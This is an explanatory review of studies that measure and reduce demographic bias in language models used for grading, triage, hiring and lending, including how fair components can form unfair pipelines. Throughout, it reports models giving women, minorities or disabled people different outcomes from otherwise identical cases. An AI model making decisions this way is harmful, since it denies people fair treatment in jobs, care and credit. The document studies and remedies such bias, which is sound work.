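The researchers had 18 models grade 3,000 real call transcripts by answering questions such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. They then changed one detail at a time. Some changes signaled the worker's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others altered background information, such as job title or past scores, or the worker's style, such as how politely they spoke. Flip rates, the share of answers that changed, ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but more accurate models were not necessarily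 fairer. These rates combine changes to protected attributes with changes to details such as job title and tone, so they don't measure discrimination alone. Some of the flips may also be noise.

Information about past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. This matters for any system that uses its earlier results in later decisions. If a system gives a worker a lower score because of her name, then uses that score in her next review, the penalty can persist even after someone removes the name.

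### Emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on the five-level scale that many US emergency departments use to decide which patients to see first. They took complaints, vital signs and medications from the records of a Boston hospital and added invented first names. The two cases in each of the 9,346 pairs differed only in the patient's name and gender. With variations in the prompt, the study included 374,275 evaluations.

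The third column of the table shows the number of times the woman's version was the less urgent one, divided by the number of times the man's was. An asterisk marks a ratio statistically indistinguishable from 1, which would mean no preference.

| Model | Flip rate | Women less urgent, per man less urgent | Flip rate without name, gender or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
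| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11* | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92* | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided beforehand to treat flip rates of up to 5% as noise, and all five models exceeded this. But they measured noise directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer on 0.4% of 500 resubmitted cases. The last column of the table suggests that some of the others are much noisier. With names and gender removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips should be noise. By that standard, Gemini clearly responded to the name or gender, while the flip rates of DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron are no evidence that they did. The comparison is imperfect because removing the patient's age may itself have made the models less consistent.

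DeepSeek's flips are evidence of bias because they went against women more often than men, whereas noise should favor neither sex. The model rated the woman as less urgent in about 765 pairs and the man in about 356, a net disadvantage for women of 4.4 percentage points. The ratio of these counts fell to 1.00 when the researchers removed name, gender and age, but was 1.25 when they removed only name and gender. They attribute this to age, but both versions of a patient have the same age, so age alone can't explain why one sex did worse. Either some other wording still differed or part of the imbalance came from how the test was run.

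A comparison of overall results would not have shown DeepSeek's pattern. For all five models, the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, well within the 5 points the researchers had set as acceptable.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the flip rate in four of the five and made all five agree less with the hospital's triage levels. DeepSeek's flip rate rose to 57.5%, while its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Despite the lower ratio, women's net disadvantage roughly doubled, to 8.6 points, because so many more cases flipped. AgentFairBench found no comparable effect of reasoning, but it used different models and far fewer cases.

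These tests use written notes, which leave out how a patient looks, breathes and walks. With the ordinary prompt, the models matched the hospital's triage level in only 35% to 44% of cases.

### Agents that play a member of a group

In all these tests, the model judges someone else. In another kind of test, researchers tell the model to act as a person from a particular group and record what it chooses. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, had six models, the newest from 2024, invent characters of different genders, races and political views. Each model then made decisions as those characters, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood. More advanced models showed less bias when asked directly which group was more likely to make a given choice, but their decisions differed more between groups when they played the characters.

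*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to everyday life. The researchers took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a situation for each activity, with two reasonable options. GPT-5.4 then played 20 characters from each group. The researchers collected 506 cases in which the groups chose differently. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character with other political views did. In another, all the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one.

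The characters were often implausibly uniform. In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. When the team gave 306 of the cases to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups ranked in the same order more than 90% of the time. But those models played the same written characters, so they may have been responding to stereotypes that GPT-5.4 had put into the descriptions.

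The atlas cannot be used to estimate how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them. They started with 804 combinations of an activity and a trait. If a situation produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could rewrite it up to three times. With four attempts at the usual 5% level, up to 19% of the combinations could produce a significant difference by chance, even if the characters' groups had no effect. The high agreement between models makes it unlikely that chance explains most of the 506 cases, but dividing 506 by 804 would not give a meaningful rate of how often such differences occur.

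The team also asked 500 US adults to look at two cases at a time and choose which deserved an AI-bias review more. Across 8,010 comparisons, people prioritized cases with higher stakes and cases where a whole group chose the same way. The size of the difference between groups mattered only for political views. Two people shown the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. People also tended to dismiss differences that matched their own stereotypes. In a case where female characters more often set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another found it realistic.

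Playing a member of a group is a different task from judging one. A model that portrays conservatives as fond of paper forms might still score conservative and liberal applicants identically. The findings matter more for assistants that act on a user's behalf. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an assistant that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, which would leave the user with less evidence in a later dispute. However, the models in the study received a full character description, while real assistants usually have to infer such traits from what they know about the user.

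### Tests with several steps and real tools

Few tests published in 2026 run an agent through several real steps and compare the results by group. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) uses multi-step tasks, including online shopping, database queries and a card game, but it assigns identities to the agent itself. In the card game, DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 with no assigned identity and 45.0 when told in the prompt that it was from Africa.

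Part of such a drop may come from assigning any identity at all, since all six racial and regional identities lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 in that game. The gap between Black and White identities was inconsistent across models. DeepSeek scored higher as a White player, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 scored higher as a Black player. Scores in the shopping and database tasks changed much less.

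*DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) came closest to testing a working agent that makes judgments about people. It studied MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model chooses which tools to use, such as one that detects diseases or one that outlines organs, and receives each result before choosing the next step. The researchers ran MedRAX with five different language models and compared accuracy, tool use and written explanations by patients' sex and age (under 60, or 60 and older).

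The agent used tools in different sequences for different patient groups. For example, it more often made repeated calls to the tool that locates a finding in the image when the patient was male or older. Accuracy gaps between groups were generally small but much larger for some tools, reaching 50% on questions where the agent had used the organ-outlining tool.

These differences do not show discrimination as a paired test would, because Xu and colleagues compared different patients, whose X-rays and illnesses also differed. A different sequence of tools may therefore have been appropriate. They also reported the size of each accuracy gap without its direction, and chance alone almost always makes such a figure greater than zero. With the language model Qwen3, for example, the age gap on one set of questions was 2.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 6.1. Because that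 range could not have included negative values, a lower end above zero does not show that a gap exists.

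## Removing bias from a single component

When a test finds that a model treats groups unequally, a developer can change the input, the prompt, the model's training, its internal calculations or the rule that turns its scores into decisions. These debiasing methods differ in what the developer has to know about people's protected attributes.

| Method | Needed to set it up | Needs each applicant's group |
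|---|---|---|
| Removing cues | A list of details that reveal group | No |
| Anti-bias instruction | Nothing | No |
| Further training | Training examples that cover the groups | No |
| Internal editing | Example texts labeled by group | No |
| Separate cutoffs | Scores, groups and true outcomes of past cases | Yes |

Checking whether a method worked always requires group information, since nobody can measure a gap without knowing or assigning the groups.

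### Removing cues from the input

The simplest method is to delete names, pronouns and photos before the model reads an application. If only the name was biasing the model's output, this removes the bias with almost no loss of accuracy. The method fails when the remaining text contains proxies, which are details that correlate with a protected attribute without stating it.

*Beyond the Name* measured how well models can infer an applicant's cultural background from a redacted résumé. The researchers wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. One version had no cultural details. The other 30 ended with lines about community work, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, some more obviously than others. Every version listed English as the only language, because earlier work had found that languages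 accounted for most of the leaked information about background. Nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, then guessed each applicant's background or answered that they could not tell.

The models named the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right with the most explicit details, and right between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time with the faintest, depending on the model. Guessing randomly among the five groups would be right 20% of the time, so the weakest model apparently could not identify the group from the faintest details.

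Software can blank out a name field, but it can't easily remove an applicant's background when it is spread across several sentences. Deleting the whole section would work better, but it would also remove evidence about the applicant. When models had to choose between a résumé with the section and the same résumé without it, they picked the fuller version about 59% to 65% of the time.

A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily use it. When the same nine models scored the résumés for a job, the results ruled out a shared difference of 0.13 points or more out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. Most of the models shortlisted everybody, so their yes-or-no decisions couldn't have shown a difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymized résumés in Singapore, however, found that men with Chinese or Caucasian markers did better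 than women with Malay or Indian ones. Its résumés varied in languages as well as hobbies, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Proxies can have much larger effects in lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small open models each decide 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The models then decided the same applications again, with the applicant's finances unchanged but with the income level and minority share of a mostly White neighborhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the original version more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, denying 54.7% of New York applications from Hispanic neighborhoods but only 34.0% of the same applications with a White neighborhood's figures. A lender could easily delete the minority share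 from the prompt, but leaving out the address would be harder because it also helps determine what the house is worth.

Some proxies are also qualifications. Fluent Spanish may reveal an applicant's background, but a clinic with Spanish-speaking patients has good reason to value it. As *PopResume* (2026) points out, tests that insert a cue by hand cannot show whether a disparity arises through such a skill or through the group itself, and only the second is a reason to remove the detail.

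### Telling the model to ignore the group

A developer can instead add a sentence to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. This takes minutes and requires no data about anyone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well this method works in hiring.

The study tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones. Each model received the same résumé, with names and pronouns varied to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and decided whether to interview the candidate. The prompts contained one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which explicitly forbade both favoring and penalizing historically disadvantaged groups.

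The instructions seemed to work in a bare prompt, where the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

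The gaps favored Black over White candidates and women over men. They remained when the researchers cut the phrases about diversity from Meta's description. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning they checked.

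This may be partly because the bare prompt made the models lenient. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates with the bare prompt and 40% to 83% with the realistic one, so there were probably fewer borderline candidates for whom a name could change the decision. The instructions may therefore have looked more effective in the simple test than they were.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, partly replicated the result using the same résumés and seven models, including newer ones such as GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Five models favored women and five favored Black-associated names, by about 3 to 5 points. The gaps may be smaller because these models reasoned before deciding. The study supports the earlier finding about the direction of the bias but did not test the internal edits that Karvonen and Marks proposed as a remedy.

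Other evidence on instructions is mixed. In a test of salary estimates for Indian applicants, *RupeeBias* (2026) found that a fairness instruction reduced disparities in most models, made almost no difference in DeepSeek V3.2 and increased them in GLM 5.1. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions, including one to disregard the neighborhood's demographics. The instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

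Telling the model that it is a fair person is no more reliable. In the salary tests by Keita and colleagues, one prompt described the model as a senior HR expert who had received formal ethics or fairness training and used standardized frameworks. Men still had an advantage with this role, which was larger than with the ordinary recruiter role in some models and smaller in others.

### Further training

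To reduce bias through training, a developer might collect pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group, label both applications in each pair with the same correct answer, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) until it produces that answer for both. The developer needs group labels for the training examples, but not for the applications the finished model evaluates. Training requires access to the weights and a lot more work than writing a prompt.

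The general post-training that most models receive affects hiring decisions too. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, explicitly stating each candidate's sex, race and disability status. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but they selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

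Comparing ten models before and after post-training isolated its effect. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large because the starting points were low. They imply that before post-training, the models selected Black candidates only about 2% more often than White ones. This supports the idea that post-training contributed to the reversed gaps in newer models, but not that it overcame an earlier preference for White candidates.

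The untrained versions also barely responded to qualifications. Post-training increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%, more than it increased the disability penalty. Disability therefore mattered somewhat less relative to education and experience, although disabled candidates lost more interviews in absolute terms than before.

Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a cause in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. In the safety portion, material advocating equal treatment was 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This could explain the difference, but they did not test whether adding such material would remove the penalty.

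Training can also teach a model to give equal answers without removing its information about which group a person belongs to. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with typically Black and White names to Gemma 3 12B. Approval rates were almost identical, at 27.1% and 27.3%, but the model's internal calculations still separated the two groups.

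### Editing the internal representation

Karvonen and Marks intervened in those internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Applications with Black names tend to produce activations that differ from those for applications with White names along a particular direction, just as two clusters of points on a map might differ mainly from east to west.

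The researchers found one direction for race and one for gender, using a simple set of invented texts with different names. For each direction, they calculated the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. While the model read a real application, they moved every activation to that midpoint and left everything else about it unchanged. If $v$ is the activation, $u_d$ the direction for attribute $d$, and $b_d$ the midpoint, the edited activation is

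$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \left(\langle v, u_d \rangle - b_d\right) u_d$$

The term $\langle v, u_d \rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 8 for Black names and 2 for White names, so the midpoint is 5. An application at 7.5 moves down by 2.5 and one at 2.4 moves up by 2.6, which leaves both at 5. The same formula applies to everyone, so the system doesn't need to know an applicant's race. Moving to the midpoint instead of to zero keeps the activation near values the model normally handles. Setting the component to zero severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

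In the realistic prompts where instructions had failed, the edit usually reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé suggested race through a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using only names.

They measured the cost in accuracy with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Share of candidates accepted, realistic prompt, before and after |
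|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that seems unlikely to explain the last row. Closing a 12-point gap by moving both groups to a rate between their original ones would change the average by at most 6 points. The edit apparently also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient toward everyone. And MMLU does not measure whether the edited model still picks the stronger candidate, which is what an employer most needs to know.

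Such edits may not work as well elsewhere. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten small models and measured how often they preferred stereotyped sentences. Each method targeted one kind of bias: gender, race, religion or profession. Only 20.6% of the interventions significantly improved a combined score for fairness and coherence on the targeted bias, and the score worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other kinds of bias. Removing a bias direction at a single layer reduced the targeted stereotypes in only 35% of attempts.

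These results don't directly contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because they come from smaller models, a test of stereotypes rather than decisions, and edits that removed the component instead of moving it to a midpoint. But any internal edit could plausibly have similar side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviors in three open models and found that steering one behavior often changed many others. Karvonen and Marks checked only race and gender, so their edit could have affected older or disabled applicants without anyone noticing.

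An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot edit the model's activations. It must either rely on the developer to do so or switch to an open model.

### Adjusting cutoffs afterward

The last opportunity to remove bias comes after the model has produced a score. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed how to choose a separate cutoff for each group so that error rates match. The method works without access to the model's internals, but it requires past cases with known outcomes and the group of every new applicant.

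Suppose a lender has records for 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group repaid their loans. With a cutoff score of 60 for everyone, the model would have approved 80% of the men who repaid but only 60% of the women who did.

| Group and cutoff | Approved, of 50 who repaid | Approved, of 50 who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Men, 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Women, 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Women, 55 | 40 | 12 |

Lowering the women's cutoff to 55 gives both groups a true positive rate of 80%, which satisfies equal opportunity. The model also classifies 78 women correctly instead of 75. The lender may still lose money, because it makes ten more good loans and seven more bad ones, and a default usually costs far more than a repaid loan earns.

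The false positive rates still differ, at 20% for men and 24% for women. Equalized odds also requires these to match, which Hardt and colleagues achieve by making some decisions at random. Suppose a cutoff of 65 would approve 30 men who repaid and 7 who defaulted. The lender could toss a coin for men who score from 60 to 64 and for women who score from 55 to 59, approve everyone above those ranges and reject everyone below them. In both groups, it would then approve an average of 70% of the people who would repay and 17% of those who would default. But men who would repay now have a 70% chance of approval instead of 80%, and two applicants with the same sex and score can get different decisions.

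*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) presents a method with a similar goal that doesn't use separate cutoffs. The method edits a model's internal representations to reduce the gap in true positive rates between men and women when a system predicts people's professions from their biographies.

Separate cutoffs can reduce disparate impact, but they have a serious legal problem. They treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which can itself be disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and a model's score for a résumé probably counts as such a test. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race or sex. Lenders also often have no record of an applicant's race for loans other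 than mortgages.

A safer course is usually to use group data for testing and development, then apply the same rule to everyone. For example, an employer could compare several cutoffs, each applied to all applicants, and choose one that selects capable people with less disparity between groups. A developer could also set a different cutoff for each group on an ensemble's combined score, but that would raise the same legal objection.

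### When a fix creates a new disadvantage

Overcorrection happens when a method removes one group's disadvantage but creates one for another group. An average can hide this. Suppose a model takes 8 points off women's scores for engineering jobs and nothing for nursing jobs, and equal numbers of women apply for each. The average penalty is 4 points. If a developer adds 4 points to every woman's score, the average gap disappears, but women still lose 4 points in engineering and men are now 4 points behind in nursing.

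A test for overcorrection has to check for gaps in both directions. The developer can run an equivalence test with a margin of, say, 2 percentage points either way, on new cases that weren't used to design the fix. Suppose a 6-point gap against women becomes a 1-point gap in their favor, with an uncertainty range from 1 point against them to 3 points in their favor. The original problem has nearly gone, but the gap against men could still exceed the 2-point margin, so the developer needs more cases.

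The test should also cover each job separately, combinations such as Black women, and attributes the fix did not target. With several groups, it needs the shuffling test as well as the noise floor, because checking the spread alone would have missed the lower scores Morla and colleagues found for White men's names.

### What a successful fix establishes

A good result shows only that the edit works under the conditions tested. Karvonen and Marks showed that the edit kept the Black–White and male–female gaps below 2.5 points in four open models when tested with their résumés and realistic prompts for information technology jobs. They did not test age, other racial groups or detailed job descriptions. These limits matter because, in their own tests of instructions, adding a paragraph about the employer was enough to undo an apparent success.

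The result also holds only for the output the test measured. In the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral 7B denied the two versions of an application at nearly the same rate. But when it denied both, it tended to list more reasons for the version from the minority neighborhood, which would give that applicant more to fix before applying again.

Settings can matter as much as prompts. Young and Matthews found that models gave very different pain treatment depending on their configuration, and they recommend testing each configuration that a hospital deploys. Switching on a reasoning mode or using a compressed version of the same model would call for a new test.

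The mix of applications can change too, even if the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose a fix reduces the penalty on women's scores to one point, and 2% of women would otherwise score less than a point above the cutoff. Those women miss out on an interview because of the penalty. If a new retriever sends the model more borderline résumés, the share of women who miss out could rise to 10%, even though the penalty is still one point.

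## Why fair components can form an unfair system

The effect of a component's bias depends on which cases the other components send it. A system can therefore be unfair even if each component is fair. Dwork and Ilvento began the formal study of this problem in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). They showed this can happen, and also that components that look unfair can form a fair system.

### Similar people, similar chances

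Dwork and Ilvento mainly use a standard called individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork had earlier proposed with four other researchers. It requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of each outcome. To apply it, someone has to set a distance $D(u,v)$ between every two people, from 0 for people who are equivalent for the task to 1 for people who are completely different. If $p_u$ is person $u$'s chance of a yes, a yes-or-no system is individually fair when, for every pair of people,

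$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$$

The distance between two equally good accountants is 0, so they must have the same chance of an interview. If the distance between two applicants is 0.1, their chances may differ by up to 10 percentage points. The rule only limits differences, so a system that tosses the same coin for every applicant satisfies it.

A paired test checks a special case of this rule. Two versions of a résumé that differ only in the name have a distance of 0, so a consistent difference in how the system treats them violates the rule. The distance between two real applicants is much harder to agree on, and Dwork and Ilvento call this the main barrier to using the standard in practice. Their theorems assume the distances are known.

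### Two ads and one space

Suppose a recruiter and a furniture seller compete for the only ad space on a web page. Ana and Beth are equally suited to the job, so the recruiter bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Ana has been looking at sofas, so the furniture seller bids for her with probability 0.8 and for Beth with probability 0.2. The furniture seller pays more, so it wins whenever both bid.

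Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task, since Ana and Beth are alike as job applicants and different as furniture buyers. But Ana can see the job ad only when the furniture seller doesn't bid for her, so her chance of seeing it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, while Beth's is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair components can form an unfair system for almost any two tasks. The only condition is that, for each task, some pair of people is neither equivalent nor completely different. Two decision rules then always exist that are individually fair when used alone. When these rules compete for the same people, they violate individual fairness for at least one task, however the system settles ties.

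The proof is short when one task always wins and two people are equivalent for the other. Let $p_u$ and $p_v$ be the chances that the winning task claims each person, and let $p'$ be the chance that the losing task would select either of them if it ran alone. The difference between their final chances for the losing task is

$$(1-p_u)\,p' - (1-p_v)\,p' = p'\,(p_v - p_u)$$

Individual fairness requires this to be zero, but it is zero only if $p'$ is zero or the winning task treats the two people alike. For Ana and Beth, it is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8), or −0.30.

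If a coin toss picked the winner whenever both advertisers bid, the difference would shrink but not disappear. Ana's chance of seeing the job ad would be 0.30 and Beth's 0.45.

The theorem shows only that some combinations are unfair, but Dwork and Ilvento expect such combinations to be common. They cite Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's study of ads for careers in science and technology. The advertiser intended the campaign to be gender-neutral, but competition for certain groups' attention caused men and women to see it at different rates.

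An agent that assigns each applicant to at most one of several vacancies creates the same kind of competition. Dwork and Ilvento describe how an employer who wants men for a technical job could exploit this by heavily promoting a single opening in team management to people whose résumés stress organizational skills. If more women than men fit that description, the management ad would keep many women from seeing the technical one.

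Correcting the totals for men and women can hide the problem instead of solving it. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and half of the women are new mothers. A home-goods advertiser buys all the ad space shown to the new mothers and none of the space shown to anyone else. A recruiter who shows a job ad to half of the remaining people in each group reaches 50 men but only 25 women. If the recruiter then shows the ad to the other 25 available women, the totals are equal at 50 each, but no new mothers have seen it. An employer often has no record of who is a parent, so it could not detect this exclusion.

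### Passing every stage and failing overall

Small disparities can accumulate across the successive stages of a hiring pipeline. Suppose each of three stages passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women who reach it, so that each stage has an impact ratio of 0.9.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| After the retriever | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| After the scoring model | 250 | 203 | 0.81 |
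| After the agent | 125 | 91 | 0.73 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the pipeline fails it because the ratios multiply to 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If a different vendor supplied each stage, all three could truthfully report a passing result. Even with a ratio of 0.95 at each stage, a pipeline would fail after five stages. Measured by the group gap, the disparity appears to shrink, from 5 percentage points after the first stage to 3.4 after the third, because few people of either sex are left.

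Ratios multiply in this way only if the tester measures each stage on the people who reach it. Suppose instead that a tester runs two filters separately on all 100 men and 100 women, and each filter passes 50 men and 50 women, so both look fair. The filters pass the same 50 men, but their choices among the women are independent, so the second filter passes only 25 of the 50 women who passed the first. When the filters run in sequence, 50% of the men and 25% of the women get through. The tester would have seen this disparity by running the second filter only on the people who passed the first.

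A third difficulty arises when a later stage compares people with each other. Suppose Maria and Tom are equally qualified. A shortlisting program chooses at random between two shortlists, one with Maria and a much stronger candidate, the other with Tom and a much weaker one, so each of the four people has a 50% chance of being shortlisted. An agent then hires the better candidate on the chosen shortlist. Tom gets the job half the time, and Maria never does. The agent would also pass a paired test, because changing Maria's name would not change its choice.

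*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that two stages of this kind can treat similar people as differently as possible, even though each stage is fair on its own. A company could cause this unfairness deliberately by placing minority employees on teams with stronger colleagues and then promoting the best performer on each team. It could also cause it with good intentions, by giving every minority employee a mentor on the team.

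### Biases that cancel

Two biased stages can also produce equal totals. In the earlier example, the retriever favored men and the scoring model favored women, and 20 people of each sex got an interview. The ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.8 at the retriever and 1.25 at the scoring model, which multiply to 1. Correcting only the scoring model left women with a lower interview rate than men.

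Correcting only the retriever creates a disparity in the other direction. The retriever now forwards 50 women instead of 40, and the scoring model advances half of them, or 25, while the number of men it advances stays at 20. The impact ratio for men is 20/25, or 0.8.

Debiasing one of two stages changes its ratio of women's to men's pass rates to 1, so the overall ratio becomes that of the other stage. If the two ratios are 0.6 and 1.25, the overall ratio is 0.75. Debiasing the second stage lowers it to 0.6, which is further from equality. Debiasing the first raises it to 1.25, which is slightly closer to equality but now favors women. When both stages favor the same group, debiasing either one brings the overall ratio closer to 1.

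When two stages have opposing biases, it is safer to correct both and release the changes together, even if the totals are equal. The ten women whom the retriever wrongly dropped are not helped when the scoring model favors other women. Each stage may also involve disparate treatment, whatever the totals are.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents and a language model answers from them. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) found that the gender biases of the language model, the search component and the document collection can conflict. The researchers reduced the bias of the whole system by deliberately biasing the search component in the opposite direction. The search component that worked best with one document collection remained the best when they varied that collection's bias. But with a new language model that has a different bias, the biases could stop offsetting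 each other.

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show that the bias of one component can be a poor predictor of the whole system's bias. They gave a system questions with two correct answers, a man and a woman, and recorded how often it named only one of them. In eight of nine topics, the search stage was more likely to include the woman's article than the man's in its top five results. Yet the complete system favored the man in four topics.

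The direction of the bias also varied by topic, for example favoring women on human rights and men on film. Across the plotted topics, gaps in opposite directions cancelled out to an average of almost exactly zero, but the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was 1.75 percentage points.

They then retrained only the reranker, which chooses the documents the language model reads. They retrained it separately for each topic and judged each change by the system's final answers. This reduced the average size of the gap by 51% on one dataset and 40% on another, without loss of accuracy. Changing one component can therefore improve the whole system, provided the developer measures the effect on the final answers. However, the gaps were small to begin with, and the main tests used a small language model from 2024.

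### When one acceptance is enough

Stages can also work as alternatives. A student needs an offer from only one college, and a borrower needs a loan from only one bank. If the decisions are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of being a yes, the chance of at least one yes in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

Dwork and Ilvento show that combining individually fair decisions can also produce an unfair result. Suppose one student has a 50% chance of admission at every college, another has a 10% chance, and the distance between them is 0.4. Each college then treats them as differently as the rule allows.

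| Applications each | Stronger student | Weaker student | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 19.0% | 56.0 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 41.0% | 55.9 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 61.3% | 38.5 |

The difference exceeds the allowed 40 points when each student sends two to eight applications, which is a realistic number. With more applications, the difference eventually disappears because both students become almost certain to get in somewhere.

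Even if every college treats equally qualified students the same, those who apply to more colleges are more likely to get into at least one. If each college independently gives a student a 50% chance, a student who can afford one application fee has a 50% chance of getting in somewhere, while a student who can afford two has a 75% chance.

Dwork and Ilvento also prove that a fair combination of decision-makers stays fair when another fair one is added, provided everybody has at least a 50% chance of success with the existing combination and at least a 50% chance with the new decision-maker. For example, if two people have chances of 90% and 60% per attempt, two attempts raise their chances of succeeding at least once to 99% and 84%, and the difference falls from 30 points to 15.

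Most job applicants have a low chance of success with each application. If one person has a 2% chance per application and another has a 1% chance, their chances of at least one success in ten applications are about 18.3% and 9.6%. The gap between them grows from one percentage point to almost nine. These figures assume employers decide independently. If every employer used the same screening model with the same settings, further applications for similar jobs would help much less.

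Two groups with the same average success rate on one application may have different rates over several. Suppose every woman has a 75% chance of success per application, while half the men are certain to succeed and the other half have a 50% chance. Both groups average 75% with one application. With two, the average chance of at least one success is 94% for women and 88% for men, because a second application doesn't help the men who were already certain to succeed.

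### Combinations that stay fair

Dwork and Ilvento's proposed remedy for competing ads, RandomizeThenClassify, first picks one of the ads at random, using the same odds for everyone, and then applies only that advertiser's rule. If each ad is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Beth would each see the job ad with a chance of 0.25. The advertisers don't need to coordinate or change their rules, but the ad space is empty more often. Ana's chance of seeing either ad falls from 0.90 to 0.65, and Beth's from 0.60 to 0.35.

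A second remedy adjusts the later decision to offset the earlier one. The furniture seller leaves Ana available 20% of the time and Beth 80% of the time. If the recruiter considers Ana whenever she is available, but Beth only a quarter of the times she is, each has a 0.10 chance of seeing the job ad. Without the furniture seller, the recruiter would select Ana with a chance of 0.5 and Beth with a chance of 0.125, so a tester who examined the recruiter alone would find a large bias against Beth, even though the system as a whole is fair.

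The adjustment achieves equality by giving Beth less without giving Ana more, and it becomes a real bias as soon as the furniture seller leaves. If a hiring system used it to offset a retriever that favored men, the scoring model would have to turn away some men at random because of their sex, which raises the same legal objection as separate cutoffs.

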